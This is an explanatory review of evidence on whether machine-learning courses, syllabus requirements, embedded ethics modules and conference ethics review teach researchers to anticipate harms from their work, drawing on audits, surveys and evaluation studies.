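# Do machine-learning training and peer review teach researchers to anticipate harms from their work?

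## What does anticipating harm mean, and how could its teaching be measured?

Machine-learning researchers build systems that learn patterns from data. Their work is often used outside the laboratory, and a method from a conference paper may end up in a camera, a hiring tool or a chatbot. Since about 2017, universities have added ethics material to their computing courses. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began to require authors to write about the consequences of their work for society, and other computing conferences have tried their own rules. These efforts rest on the assumptions that researchers can learn to anticipate harm and that those who anticipate it will work differently. Each assumption needs separate evidence, because a student can learn to list a technology's dangers and still build it as planned.

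The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition in its advice to conference organisers. It also quotes the rules of the USENIX Security conference, which count a violation of someone's rights as a negative outcome even when it causes no tangible damage. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes narrow impacts, which come from the research process itself, from broad impacts, which include the effects of later applications.

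Suppose a doctoral student and her supervisor plan to copy a million face photographs from the public pages of a photo-sharing site. They will use the dataset to train software to recognise the same person at different ages. Copying the photographs without asking anyone is a narrow harm, if it is a harm. It would be a broad harm if a stalker used software trained on them to track down a former partner.

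### Unintended and unanticipated consequences

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the "unanticipated consequences" of deliberate action, meaning results, good or bad, that nobody foresaw. Most writers now say "unintended consequences". Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, point out that the two terms differ. Unanticipated consequences are always unintended, but people often foresee consequences they do not intend.

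If the student knows that face software tends to make more mistakes with dark-skinned women and publishes anyway, those mistakes are unintended but anticipated. If a blackmailer uses her dataset to identify people in anonymous dating profiles, and that possibility never crossed her mind, the harm is both unintended and unanticipated. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock's argument that loose talk of unintended consequences lets people disown results they could easily have foreseen.

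The student is responsible for deciding to accept the mistakes she expected. She is responsible for the blackmail, at most, because she didn't think hard enough to foresee it, and it is difficult to blame her at all if nobody could have. Lessons in foresight can help only with harms that a researcher could have foreseen but missed. If she foresaw the harm and accepted it, she needs a reason or a rule to act on what she already knows.

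Anticipation has a more specific meaning in the literature on responsible innovation, which concerns how scientists and funders should steer new technology. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made it one of four parts of their 2013 framework, along with reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. In their sense, researchers anticipate by asking "what if" about several possible futures, rather than by forecasting, and they ask early enough for the answers to affect the design.

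How well machine-learning researchers can anticipate harms is open to dispute. Prunkl and colleagues think these researchers are well placed to spot possible applications and technical weaknesses, since they know the methods best. But Prunkl and colleagues suggest that asking computer scientists for an ethical assessment of social consequences may be as misplaced as asking an ethicist whether a method for computing fairness is feasible. It could also lead researchers to believe that writing a paragraph settles the ethical question.

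### From idea to published paper

A project usually starts with a question, often one that an earlier paper left open. If the work needs money, the researchers write a grant proposal. They collect or choose data, train models, run experiments and compare the results with older methods. Then they write a paper and submit it to a conference, usually without their names on it.

A senior researcher called an area chair oversees a batch of submissions and gathers reports on each from several reviewers, who are also researchers. The reviewers judge whether the work is correct, new and important. The authors answer in a rebuttal, sometimes with new experiments, and after a discussion the conference accepts or rejects the paper. If it is rejected, the authors commonly revise it and submit it to the next large conference, where new reviewers judge it afresh. Many authors also post a preprint, a public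 copy that no reviewer has yet approved. Cranor and colleagues warn that preprint archives do not offer the oversight that conferences and traditional publishers do. The student's photographs could therefore be circulating before any reviewer opens her paper.

Teachers can ask a researcher to consider harms before she has a project, through a separate ethics course or an embedded ethics module, a short ethics unit inside a technical course. A funder can ask about risks in the proposal. At Stanford, for example, researchers must complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before they receive certain grants. A conference can ask for a broader impact statement, which discusses the possible good and bad consequences of the work for society. It can also ask for answers to a paper checklist, a list of questions on good research practice. During review, a technical reviewer or area chair can raise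 an ethics flag, which sends the submission to ethics review, an extra reading by someone with expertise in ethics, law, privacy or a related field.

Prunkl and colleagues compared several of these measures. The first row below is an addition to their comparison.

| Measure | Research it reaches | Harms in view | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| University course | Whatever its students later do | Depends on the syllabus | Before the project |
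| Funder's impact criterion | All proposals | Broad, but applicants mostly describe benefits | Early |
| Institutional review board | Studies of human subjects | Narrow | Early |
| NeurIPS impact statement (2020) | All but very theoretical papers | Broad | Late |

Timing limits what each kind of review can achieve. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, argue that ethical reflection belongs at the start, before researchers have fixed their data, models and evaluation methods. By the time the student submits her paper, she has copied a million photographs. Reviewers can still press her to delete some or restrict access, but they cannot give anyone the chance to refuse beforehand. A panel that reviews a proposal, however, has to guess what the project will produce.

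### The gap that institutional review boards leave

Universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which examine the risks to people who take part in research and can stop a study. In the United States, IRBs work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual whom the investigator studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses.

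The face dataset could fall outside review for two reasons. First, pictures on a public page may not count as "private" information, a term that covers settings where people reasonably expect nobody to record them and details they expect to stay out of public view. Second, even if the pictures do count as private, the Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Under the regulation, a board that did review the project "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so it would not consider the stalker or the blackmailer. Bernstein and colleagues add that boards such as Stanford's do not treat a study as human-subjects research when its topic is an algorithm, so they never review most AI research.

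The boundary is not completely rigid. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to reduce risks to living people who are exposed to research without being its subjects. The committee observes that many boards already do this. However, the recommendation is only advice, and it suits risks to an identifiable bystander much better than risks from a change in how police forces watch crowds.

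Conference forms that ask about IRB approval have the same narrow scope. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which follows the NeurIPS format, includes a checklist question about risks to study participants and IRB approval. Authors may answer "not applicable" if they used neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. The paper correctly gives that answer, which doesn't address what others might do with the results. USENIX Security warns authors that a board's approval does not relieve them of thinking about ethics, but several researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues said they rely on approval in that way.

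### The 2018 proposal to use peer review

In 2018, members of the ACM's Future of Computing Academy proposed to fill this gap through peer review. In *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021, a repost of the 2018 text), they argued that computer scientists routinely praise the benefits of their inventions to society and leave out the costs. Reviewers should therefore require papers and grant proposals to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with evidence for each. Papers could discuss these impacts in a new section near the end.

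Hecht and colleagues suggested a first test of what is "reasonable": authors should address a relevant harm if the media have reported widely on it. The test is easy to apply and fair to authors, but it demands little anticipation because other people have already noticed the harm.

They thought reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal that would probably do more harm than good, since taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. They thought a paper with the same prospects should still be published, but that universities should consider a researcher's choice of projects when they hire and promote. Someone who keeps choosing antisocial research, in their view, should find it hard to get or keep a post.

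Hecht and colleagues also answered objections they expected. One was that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that papers and proposals already predict benefits, and that many harms, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on jobs, were obvious years in advance. They admitted that some papers would suffer unfairly while standards were still forming. They also expected boilerplate, meaning stock sentences that authors reuse from paper to paper, but thought even that was better than silence.

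Hecht and colleagues expected the rule to give researchers an incentive to change the technologies themselves, although it requires only that authors write something. They acknowledged that this effect was a hypothesis. In one of their examples, the inventor of a new system for online piecework ideally redesigns it so that it no longer encourages very low pay. That would happen only if reviewers insist on a serious discussion, authors expect this when they plan the work, and the expectation outweighs the attractions of the original plan.

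### Five levels of effect

A course or a review rule can affect researchers at five levels, which the face dataset illustrates.

1. **Meeting the material.** The student's machine-learning course includes a lecture on privacy in image collections. A syllabus audit, which counts or codes what course descriptions and syllabi say is taught, can pick this up. It cannot show whether she listened.
2. **Noticing harms when prompted.** In a class exercise she reads about a face dataset and names consent and surveillance as problems. The question has done part of the work, since it told her that there was something to find.
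3. **Writing about harms.** Her own paper includes a sentence on surveillance. Anyone can count such sentences, but she may have written hers an hour before the deadline.
4. **Changing the paper.** An ethics reviewer objects, and she adds a paragraph on limitations and withdraws a claim that the software is ready for police use. The photographs and the download link stay as they were.
5. **Changing the research.** She asks people for permission, removes pictures of children, tests the software separately on different skin tones or gives the data only to researchers whose plans she has checked. She might also drop the project.

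Small details separate the last two levels. Adding a request that readers not use the data for surveillance changes the paper, while an access procedure that excludes surveillance companies changes the release, and so the research.

Researchers do not have to pass through the levels in order. The student may change her research by removing the children's pictures only because a funder demands it, without having foreseen or learned anything. It would be better evidence of learning if she raised the problem in her next project before anybody asked. The fifth level also does not measure harm itself, because a changed dataset can still do damage and another laboratory may produce one that was abandoned.

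### Weak points in the evidence

Much of what is known about the higher levels comes from researchers' own accounts. Researchers who have just gone through an ethics process know which answers sound responsible, and may sincerely credit the process with changes they would have made anyway. People who answer surveys about ethics are also likely to be those who care about it. Both problems tend to make courses and reviews look more effective than they are.

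When a conference imposes a rule on every author at once, there is no comparison group to show what authors would have done without it. Evaluators can then overestimate or underestimate the rule's effect, because AI technology, the law and press coverage of AI have all changed since 2020. If papers discuss surveillance more often than they used to, the cause may be the rule or the press coverage.

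Abandoned projects create the opposite error. If the student gives up the face dataset after a lecture or a talk with her supervisor, there is no submission to flag, and a study of published papers will miss what may be the largest effect. Of the 20 computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed, three had ended a project or given up an idea over consequences of this kind. Cranor and colleagues recommend that conference organisers publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes. These records could show part of what happens to submitted papers, but they would not include projects abandoned before submission.

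## How much ethics and risk content do machine-learning students meet?

Most of the evidence on what students meet, the first of the five levels, comes from course descriptions and syllabi. *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, 2019) found that ethics was seldom part of core technical courses. According to *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), that audit covered all 186 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at the 20 highest-ranked US computer science programmes. It found an ethics-related topic, such as privacy, fairness or bias, in the description or syllabus of 36 courses, some of which were courses about ethics. Among technical courses alone the share was 12%, even though the researchers gave doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt.

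*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) examined 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities and found AI ethics content in 83 of them (8.7%). Most of those 83 were broader technical courses that gave the topic one or two sessions.

### Why the two figures do not show a decline

Saltz and colleagues' 12% leaves out courses about ethics, which the 8.7% includes. Including them would raise the 12% to 19% (36 of 186) and make the drop look steeper. But Saltz and colleagues also accepted any mention of a topic like privacy, whereas Aljedaani and Parthasarathy looked for AI ethics specifically. A class on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset, could therefore count toward the 12% without any discussion of ethics. The documents differed as well, since Saltz and colleagues relied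 on the course description when they had no syllabus.

The range of AI courses has probably changed too. Suppose a department teaches ten AI courses, two of which cover ethics. It then adds ten courses on subjects such as language models and robotics, none of which covers ethics. The share of courses covering ethics falls from 20% to 10%, even though the original two haven't changed. A percentage of courses also gives a seminar of 12 students the same weight as a lecture course of 600. To detect a trend, researchers would have to survey the same universities again with the same counting rule, and preferably count students.

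*AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) found AI ethics in 75 of 3,395 syllabi, or 2.2%. The syllabi covered computer science, information technology and related subjects at leading engineering institutions, so many of the courses may have had little to do with AI. If only a quarter of the courses concerned AI, and all 75 were in that quarter, the share among AI courses would be 8.8%, almost the same as in the United States.

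The Indian audit is more informative about depth. Of the 75 courses, 60% gave AI ethics a single session, 20% gave it two, 13% gave it a week of three to five sessions, and only 7% were entirely about AI ethics. More than 90% of syllabi listed no ethics reading, and none documented an assessment on it, though Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that a general exam may have included a question on it. Garrett and colleagues examined 20 US technical courses that mentioned ethics. One listed it as a topic for discussion "if time allows", and most left it to the last two classes, when students have probably already chosen the data for their final projects.

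A course's syllabus can understate how much ethics its students meet, because a lecturer may discuss a biased dataset without having listed it, and some departments cover AI in a compulsory general ethics course. It can also overstate it, if the lecturer runs out of time in the last week. The syllabi that researchers can find are also not a random sample. Mittal and colleagues suspect that they over-represent teachers who are comfortable sharing their materials, and fewer than half of the 100 institutions they searched had put curricula or syllabi on their official websites. For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) appealed for syllabi at a conference and online, but got very few replies and ended up with 24, mostly from public repositories.

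### What undergraduate degrees require

Degree requirements are a firmer measure, because students must meet them to graduate. US accreditation rules call for computing graduates to understand ethical and social issues, but universities decide how to teach this. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (Weichert and colleagues) reviewed 250 computer science programmes around the world and found that almost half of the universities offered no course in computing ethics. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) studied 100 programmes in the United States. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) analysed the new undergraduate majors and minors in AI as of April 2026.

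| Programmes | Requirement | Share with the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 250 bachelor's programmes worldwide (*Do I Have to Take This Class?*) | A separate computing ethics course | 33% |
| 100 US bachelor's programmes (Barkhuff and Zegura) | Ethics instruction of any kind | 55% |
| 66 US majors in AI (Muzny and colleagues) | A course on AI ethics | 37.9% |
| 87 US minors in AI (Muzny and colleagues) | A course on AI ethics | 24.1% |

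Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, points out that Barkhuff and Zegura counted ethics taught inside technical courses, while Weichert and colleagues did not. This difference in method and the difference in countries probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 55%.

AI majors require an ethics course about as often as they require deep learning or language processing, which is better than one might expect from the syllabus audits. More of them, 77%, require machine learning. Students can complete most of these majors, and three quarters of the minors, without a course on AI ethics, though they may encounter the subject in a general ethics course or a technical one.

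### Which harms the courses cover

Bias is the most common ethics topic in US courses. Garrett and colleagues coded the topics of 31 standalone AI ethics classes and found bias in 87%, automation and robots (including job losses, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons) in 71%, law and policy in 55%, and privacy in 32%. Aljedaani and Parthasarathy list bias, privacy, transparency and social impact as the usual themes in their more recent sample. In India, 42% of the courses with any AI ethics covered privacy and law, and only 18% covered bias.

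Garrett and colleagues found that the ethics content in the 20 technical classes was mostly about bias, fairness and privacy, and they suspect that teachers often treated these as mathematical problems. The student with the face dataset could learn in such a class to compare error rates across skin tones, but probably not to ask whether she should copy the photographs, because only one of the 20 classes touched on the ethics of data collection.

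Nobody appears to have counted courses on deliberate misuse, dangerous capabilities (such as a model's ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon) or catastrophic risk. A few audits counted related topics. In *More Than "If Time Allows"*, 26% of the standalone classes covered the future of AI, a category that included both superintelligence and the future of jobs. Mittal and colleagues found safety and robustness in 16% of their 75 courses, which is 12 courses out of 3,395. That category included safe reinforcement learning and resistance to adversarial inputs, so a course could qualify without mentioning catastrophic risk.

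Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, sorted 285 topics from 24 AI ethics syllabi dated 2023 to 2025. Only nine topics, about 3%, concerned artificial general intelligence, the singularity or other future scenarios. This is the best recent indication that ethics courses spend little time on such risks, but it is weak because more than half of the courses came from outside science and engineering, and because Hooper searched for phrases like "AI ethics course", which may miss courses with "AI safety" in their titles. A lecture on how criminals use today's chatbots would fall under a separate category for present-day applications.

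Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2023), in *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, analysed syllabi from 166 courses at 105 universities, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. This produced five subject groups: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security and applications. None of these is catastrophic risk, but a rare topic would easily go unnoticed within one of only five groups. Computer science departments taught just 71 of the courses, so many of the students may never build a machine-learning system.

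Some universities teach separate courses on AI safety. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as examples, not as a full count. Phan and colleagues also taught a seven-week graduate elective to 35 students in Japan in 2024. Lectures covered attacks on models, such as poisoned training data, and the problem of giving a system the wrong goal. For the final project, each team chose a risk, identified who might suffer from it, planned tests for it and proposed ways to reduce it. The project came closer to teaching anticipation than most of what the audits record, because students had to work out a harm and a response themselves.

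Harvard's autumn 2025 course on AI alignment and safety had 65 students, according to Harvard's course evaluation (2025). The head teaching assistant's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that students learned to replicate important safety papers. The instructor's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* lists topics including catastrophic risks, economic effects and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. The instructor compares the course to a "tasting menu" because many of the topics deserve their own course.

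### Why instructors leave ethics out

Few instructors who answer surveys object to teaching ethics. Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani (2026), in *Who Teaches AI Ethics?*, surveyed 91 US instructors and found a strong inclination to include AI ethics, along with several persistent barriers. Smith, Payne and Klassen (2022) and their co-authors had found much the same among 138 computing instructors. Fiesler, in *AI Ethics for All*, lists the barriers from that earlier survey:

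- they already had too much material to cover;
- they had too little control over the curriculum;
- they did not see how ethics related to their course;
- they felt they lacked the expertise.

Surveys about teaching ethics mostly attract people who already care about it, but of the 318 US educators who answered the survey behind *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (2025), 56 had never taught ethics. In Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs*, Grace Barkhuff, a doctoral student who ran surveys there, says some educators resist teaching ethics because they never studied it themselves. Others think technical material does more for students' job prospects, and some fear bringing politics into the classroom.

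Dougherty takes the shortage of time seriously but doubts that it is reason enough to leave out ethics. Machine learning and software engineering courses are crowded too, and some have made room for it, usually with a module of one session or less. Dougherty suggests, for example, a fifteen-minute discussion straight after a proof that no program can check every other program's behaviour. Students could discuss companies that promise fully reliable content moderation. Short discussions are a reasonable answer to the lack of time, but they do not help a lecturer who feels unqualified to lead them. At Harvard, philosophers design such modules with the computer scientists who teach the course. More than 300 educators in Barkhuff's undergraduate study also tended to prefer teaching teams from several disciplines. These teams need administrative support because a single department normally runs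 a course.

Large enrolments make discussion even harder. Georgia Tech requires its computing undergraduates to take one ethics course, which it used to teach in small sections. As student numbers grew, the course became a large lecture with smaller classes led by teaching assistants.

### Master's and doctoral students

Many people who write conference papers are doctoral students, so their training matters more here than an undergraduate requirement. Barkhuff surveyed associate chairs and associate deans of graduate studies at 81 US computing programmes about ethics in master's degrees. Georgia Tech, which does not require an ethics course for its master's students, reports that 72% of respondents thought master's programmes should require ethics, but only 46% said their institution required a course.

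The survey pointed to several obstacles. An ethics course would displace a technical one, some faculty think undergraduate teaching already covers the subject, and faculty do not know what ethics training their graduate students have had. They cannot safely assume it was enough, because only a third of the bachelor's programmes that Weichert and colleagues reviewed required a separate ethics course, and graduate students often come from another university or country.

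There are no comparable figures for doctoral programmes, but there are examples of individual requirements. Loyola University Chicago's *Computer Science (PhD)* page lists a course in responsible conduct of research as a requirement for all doctoral students, and the university's catalogue describes it as a two-day training. A French decree of 2016 requires doctoral schools to train their students in research ethics and scientific integrity. Training of this kind usually concentrates on topics such as fabricated data, plagiarism and authorship, so a student could complete it without considering how others might misuse their work, such as a stalker using face-recognition software.

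An older study funded by the US National Science Foundation compared graduate computing programmes at several institutions. According to the summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, faculty were most optimistic about their students' preparation where the programme required an ethics course. Where the programme had no explicit commitment to ethics, all the faculty thought their students were unprepared. Students' own sense of preparation was much more closely associated with the ethics they had encountered as undergraduates than with anything in their graduate studies. Both results are based on impressions, so neither shows that the students were actually better prepared.

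The University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment* is unusually close to real conference reviewing. Students act as NeurIPS ethics reviewers, after reading the conference's 2021 ethics guidelines and a blog post about them. Each student chooses a paper she has not read before from five published machine-learning papers, and she may not look it up online. The teachers have hidden all discussion of ethical concerns in the copies they hand out, and she reviews the paper as though it never had any.

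The instructions suggest questions about both narrow and broad harms. The student considers how the work could hurt society, what might reduce the harm and whether the paper discusses these measures. She also considers whether the researchers behaved ethically and, if the paper gives too little information to judge, what is missing. If the face dataset paper were one of the five, she would have to notice that it never mentioned consent, which is harder than criticising a bad consent form.

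The review is about 300 words, or more if the paper raises many issues, and the grade depends on how carefully the student considers them. Students can read real ethics reviews as models, along with the discussions with authors that followed, including those for a paper on identifying people from dental evidence. After handing in their own reviews, they may read their classmates' reviews. After the deadline, the teachers post links to the official NeurIPS reviews so that students can see what they missed.

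An ordinary ethics essay gives students no such comparison, although the official reviewers may have missed things too. One stated aim is to train students as "qualified" ethics reviewers, which seems ambitious for a single short review. Students are also told to look for harms, and they review other people's finished work, so they get no practice in raising a concern unasked before collecting data for their own project.

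## Does ethics teaching change what students notice or do?

Most evaluations of ethics teaching ask students how they feel about ethics or whether they enjoyed the lessons. In *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025) also tested how well students in a graduate machine-learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder could explain what might go wrong with an AI system. They found that the students' attitudes hardly changed over the semester, while the concerns they wrote down became slightly more detailed.

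### A machine-learning course in Colorado

The course ran in spring 2024 and added ethical questions to its ordinary technical assignments. For the first homework, students predicted breast cancer survival from tumour characteristics and patient demographics. They then discussed whether the model would work in real hospitals and whether it was biased against some groups. In another homework, they predicted how employable people were from sound and physiological recordings of job interviews, and discussed what might happen if companies hired this way. Lectures covered fairness and explainability (methods for showing why a model produced a particular output).

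For the final project, teams built a model that detected depression from recorded speech. They had to check whether the model leaked private information about the speakers, look for bias between social groups and try algorithms that reduce that bias. Saltz and colleagues had earlier written modules that add ethical questions to standard assignments such as linear regression. The Colorado course went further by having students build ethical criteria into their code. One criterion was "equality of opportunity", which compares how often a model gives a good outcome to the members of each group who deserve one.

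The project gave students some practice in changing a system in response to a harm, although their teacher had told them which harms to look for. The researchers judged the course by two surveys, one in the first week and one in the last, and not by the students' projects. Of the 86 students they invited, 38 answered the first survey, 66 the second and 33 both.

In each survey, students rated 28 statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), for example on whether people should always review an AI system's decisions. They also wrote about three imaginary systems, and said what questions or concerns they would have about each:

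- software that estimates lung damage from COVID-19, which its makers had trained on X-rays from a single private hospital;
- a phone system that records people's voices in daily life and warns their doctor about signs of depression;
- a tool that picks ten job applicants for interview from their CVs.

Jayapal and colleagues grouped 25 of the 28 statements into four attitudes and found no significant change in the ratings for any of them, either between the two sets of responses or within the 33 students who answered twice. One of the four, agreement with the statements about ethical design, had little room to improve because it already averaged 2.5 out of 3.

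Essays in the second survey did discuss themes such as privacy and human oversight in more depth. The researchers scored each theme 0 if a student didn't mention it, 1 for a bare remark such as "privacy is a concern", 2 for explaining the problem in context, and 3 for analysing how it conflicted with other aims, such as accuracy. The average score rose from 1.40 among the 38 students in the first survey to 1.60 among the 66 in the second. The 33 students who answered both gained 0.285 on average. A rise of 0.2 is equivalent to one concern in five moving up a step, for instance from a bare mention of privacy to an explanation of whose recordings could leak and how.

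However, students touched on about 1.7 themes per essay both times, so they seem to have become better at explaining problems without noticing more of them. Noticing problems matters at least as much for anticipating harms. A student who writes well about biased error rates in her face dataset may still never consider that a stalker could use it.

The scoring has weaknesses too. One researcher scored every essay, and two others checked a 15% sample. The checkers agreed with the first researcher's depth scores for fairness only about half the time, so the team dropped fairness, one of the course's main topics, from the analysis. The researchers also could not tell whether students had used AI tools to write their answers.

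Perhaps the most useful finding is that students whose ratings expressed more concern about ethics did not write deeper essays. The correlations between the four attitudes and essay depth were between −0.12 and 0.12, and none was significant. This is a reason not to substitute attitude questionnaires for tests of what students notice, but many other evaluations measure little besides attitudes.

On the five-level scale, the essays belong at the second level, noticing harms when prompted, because the question told students to look for concerns.

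### What a comparison class would add

In the Colorado study, students' essays became deeper during the semester, but the study cannot show that the ethics material caused the change. The students were also taking other courses, learning more about machine learning and perhaps reading news about AI. By the last week, they had already seen the three essay questions. The 33 who completed both surveys were 38% of those invited, and they may have been unusually interested.

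If a second machine-learning class had answered the same surveys without any ethics material and its essay scores had also risen by 0.2 points, the ethics material would probably have added nothing. If its scores had stayed at 1.4, the ethics material would be the most likely explanation for the first class's gain. Students who choose a course with ethics in it may still differ from those who choose one without, so random assignment is better where a university can arrange it.

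Wiese, Patil and colleagues raise the same problem in their review of the field, *AI ethics education*. In one study they discuss, pupils scored higher on a test of AI literacy after spending three months learning about AI and its ethics. Wiese and colleagues would expect some improvement over such a long period, and call the positive result "trivial".

A study without a comparison class is more informative when it finds no change. If the Colorado course had greatly changed students' attitudes, the questionnaire would probably have detected it, at least for attitudes whose scores started well below the maximum. But a sample of 33 can easily miss a small change.

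### Modules inside technical courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, a well-known programme of embedded ethics modules, grew out of two popular electives that combined computer science with ethics (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, *Embedded EthiCS*, 2018). The teachers noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once absorbed in a technical design task. They concluded that students needed to practise ethical reasoning repeatedly, alongside technical work, until it became a habit.

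Each course gets a teaching assistant from the philosophy department, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow. The assistant and the course's professor choose a technical topic that raises an ethical problem and develop case studies for a module of one or two class sessions. The assistant leads the sessions and designs an assignment. Grosz and colleagues found that students take the module more seriously when the professor attends and the assignment counts, even slightly, towards the grade.

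In the machine-learning module, the philosopher introduced theories of wrongful discrimination. Students then discussed an employer whose hiring practices had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with race. They also learned that some definitions of fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once mathematically. For the assignment, they designed a hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

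A module on large data systems came closer to the problem of the face dataset, because students debated whether drawing unforeseen conclusions from information someone has made public violates that person's privacy. In a course on interactive systems, students played software developers who had to decide whether to make a website accessible to disabled people, even if that meant working in their own time. This exercise made students consider what they would give up to do the right thing, which an essay about possible harms usually does not.

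The first skill the modules aim to teach is to "identify and anticipate ethical problems". The evaluation of the pilot, which covered 14 courses between 2017 and 2018, used a short student survey after the session and did not test that skill. In every course, more than 80% agreed that the session was interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. These answers show that students met the material, which is the first level, and mostly liked it. Grosz and colleagues expected the effect to compound as students met ethics in course after course, and did not expect one module to be enough.

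A University of Toronto team went further by using a comparison group. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* page summarises three of the team's studies. In the first, published in 2022, Diane Horton and colleagues added two modules on contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic to an introductory programming course for computer science majors. Students argued for the position of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first, and did a short writing task worth 1% of their grade.

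Before and after, students answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The maximum score was 42. Somerset, in *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, gives these averages:

| Group | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course with two modules | 217 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| Course without modules | 624 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

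The comparison group makes this result much stronger than one from a simple before-and-after study. Both groups started with nearly the same score and lived through the same months of pandemic news, but only the scores of students who took the modules changed much. Their gain of about four points is 0.7 points per question, if each question had a maximum of seven.

Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the courses at random, and the groups differed. Women made up 24% of the students with modules and 38% of those without. Of the students with modules, 6% were the first in their family to attend university or college, compared with 15% of those without. These differences could have affected how students responded, though they seem unlikely to explain the whole gain.

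A larger doubt is whether confidence indicates skill at all. The student with the face dataset could leave such a module more confident that she can spot ethical issues and still not notice that nobody in her photographs consented. The Toronto result does not quite reach the second level because the students rated their own ability to identify problems. Somerset suggests that future work test that ability on specific scenarios.

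The team's second study, from 2023, examined the effect of encountering modules in several courses, which bears on Harvard's expectation that their benefits compound. The results suggested that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to keep students interested and confident. More modules were not necessarily better. This counts against compounding but doesn't rule it out, because skill at finding problems might keep growing with practice after interest and confidence have levelled off.

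*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from Northeastern University's own programme of modules. The researchers did the study because the popularity of such modules had grown faster than the evidence of their benefits.

### What evaluations usually measure

Studies of ethics teaching commonly rely on attitudes and self-assessment. Wiese and colleagues searched for studies of AI ethics teaching published between 2018 and January 2023, and narrowed 2,668 records to 25 papers that contained data on actual teaching or on the curriculum. The teaching was aimed at schoolchildren in 11 of these papers and at university students in 10. None was aimed specifically at AI experts.

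The most common quantitative method was comparing students' answers before and after the course. Researchers also examined students' work, such as stories and projects, but often gave little detail about what it showed. Only two papers mentioned an exam, and a fifth of the papers described no assessment. Ethical reasoning was the most common goal, but only three papers stated explicit learning objectives, and without these it is hard to say what would count as failing.

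Assessing student work is not enough if the standard is low. Wiese and colleagues discuss a course whose teacher concluded from the final projects that students could analyse some ethical issues and apply principles to them. They object that this treats a complicated skill as something a student either has or lacks, when an assessment should show how well the student does it. To measure how well students anticipate harms, one could ask a student and a group of experts to list the possible harms of the same project, then count how many of the experts' harms the student also found and how many of the student's were far-fetched.

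*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had been taught computing ethics scored higher on critical consciousness, roughly an awareness of how technology can reinforce injustice and a sense that one can do something about it. The survey cannot separate the effect of the teaching from the interests of the students who sought it out. Students also consistently rated technical training as more important than ethical training. The researchers worry that current teaching may encourage students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles, as Garrett and colleagues suspected of technical courses in the United States.

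Wiese and colleagues consider it unclear whether this teaching changes behaviour. They cite a 2024 review by Albarracín and others, which found that interventions focused on knowledge and general skills have a negligible effect on what people do. They also cite three experiments from 2011 in which people behaved less ethically after being prompted to deliberate. These experiments are poor evidence that ethics courses do damage, because a brief laboratory prompt is very different from a semester of teaching. But they do count against the assumption that reasoning more about ethics automatically improves behaviour.

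### Experiments on decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomized test of a very light form of ethics teaching. The participants were 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was built on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based most of the dilemmas on questions developers had posted online, an earlier study of business students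 and recent scandals.

The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded two students who had apparently not spent time with the code.

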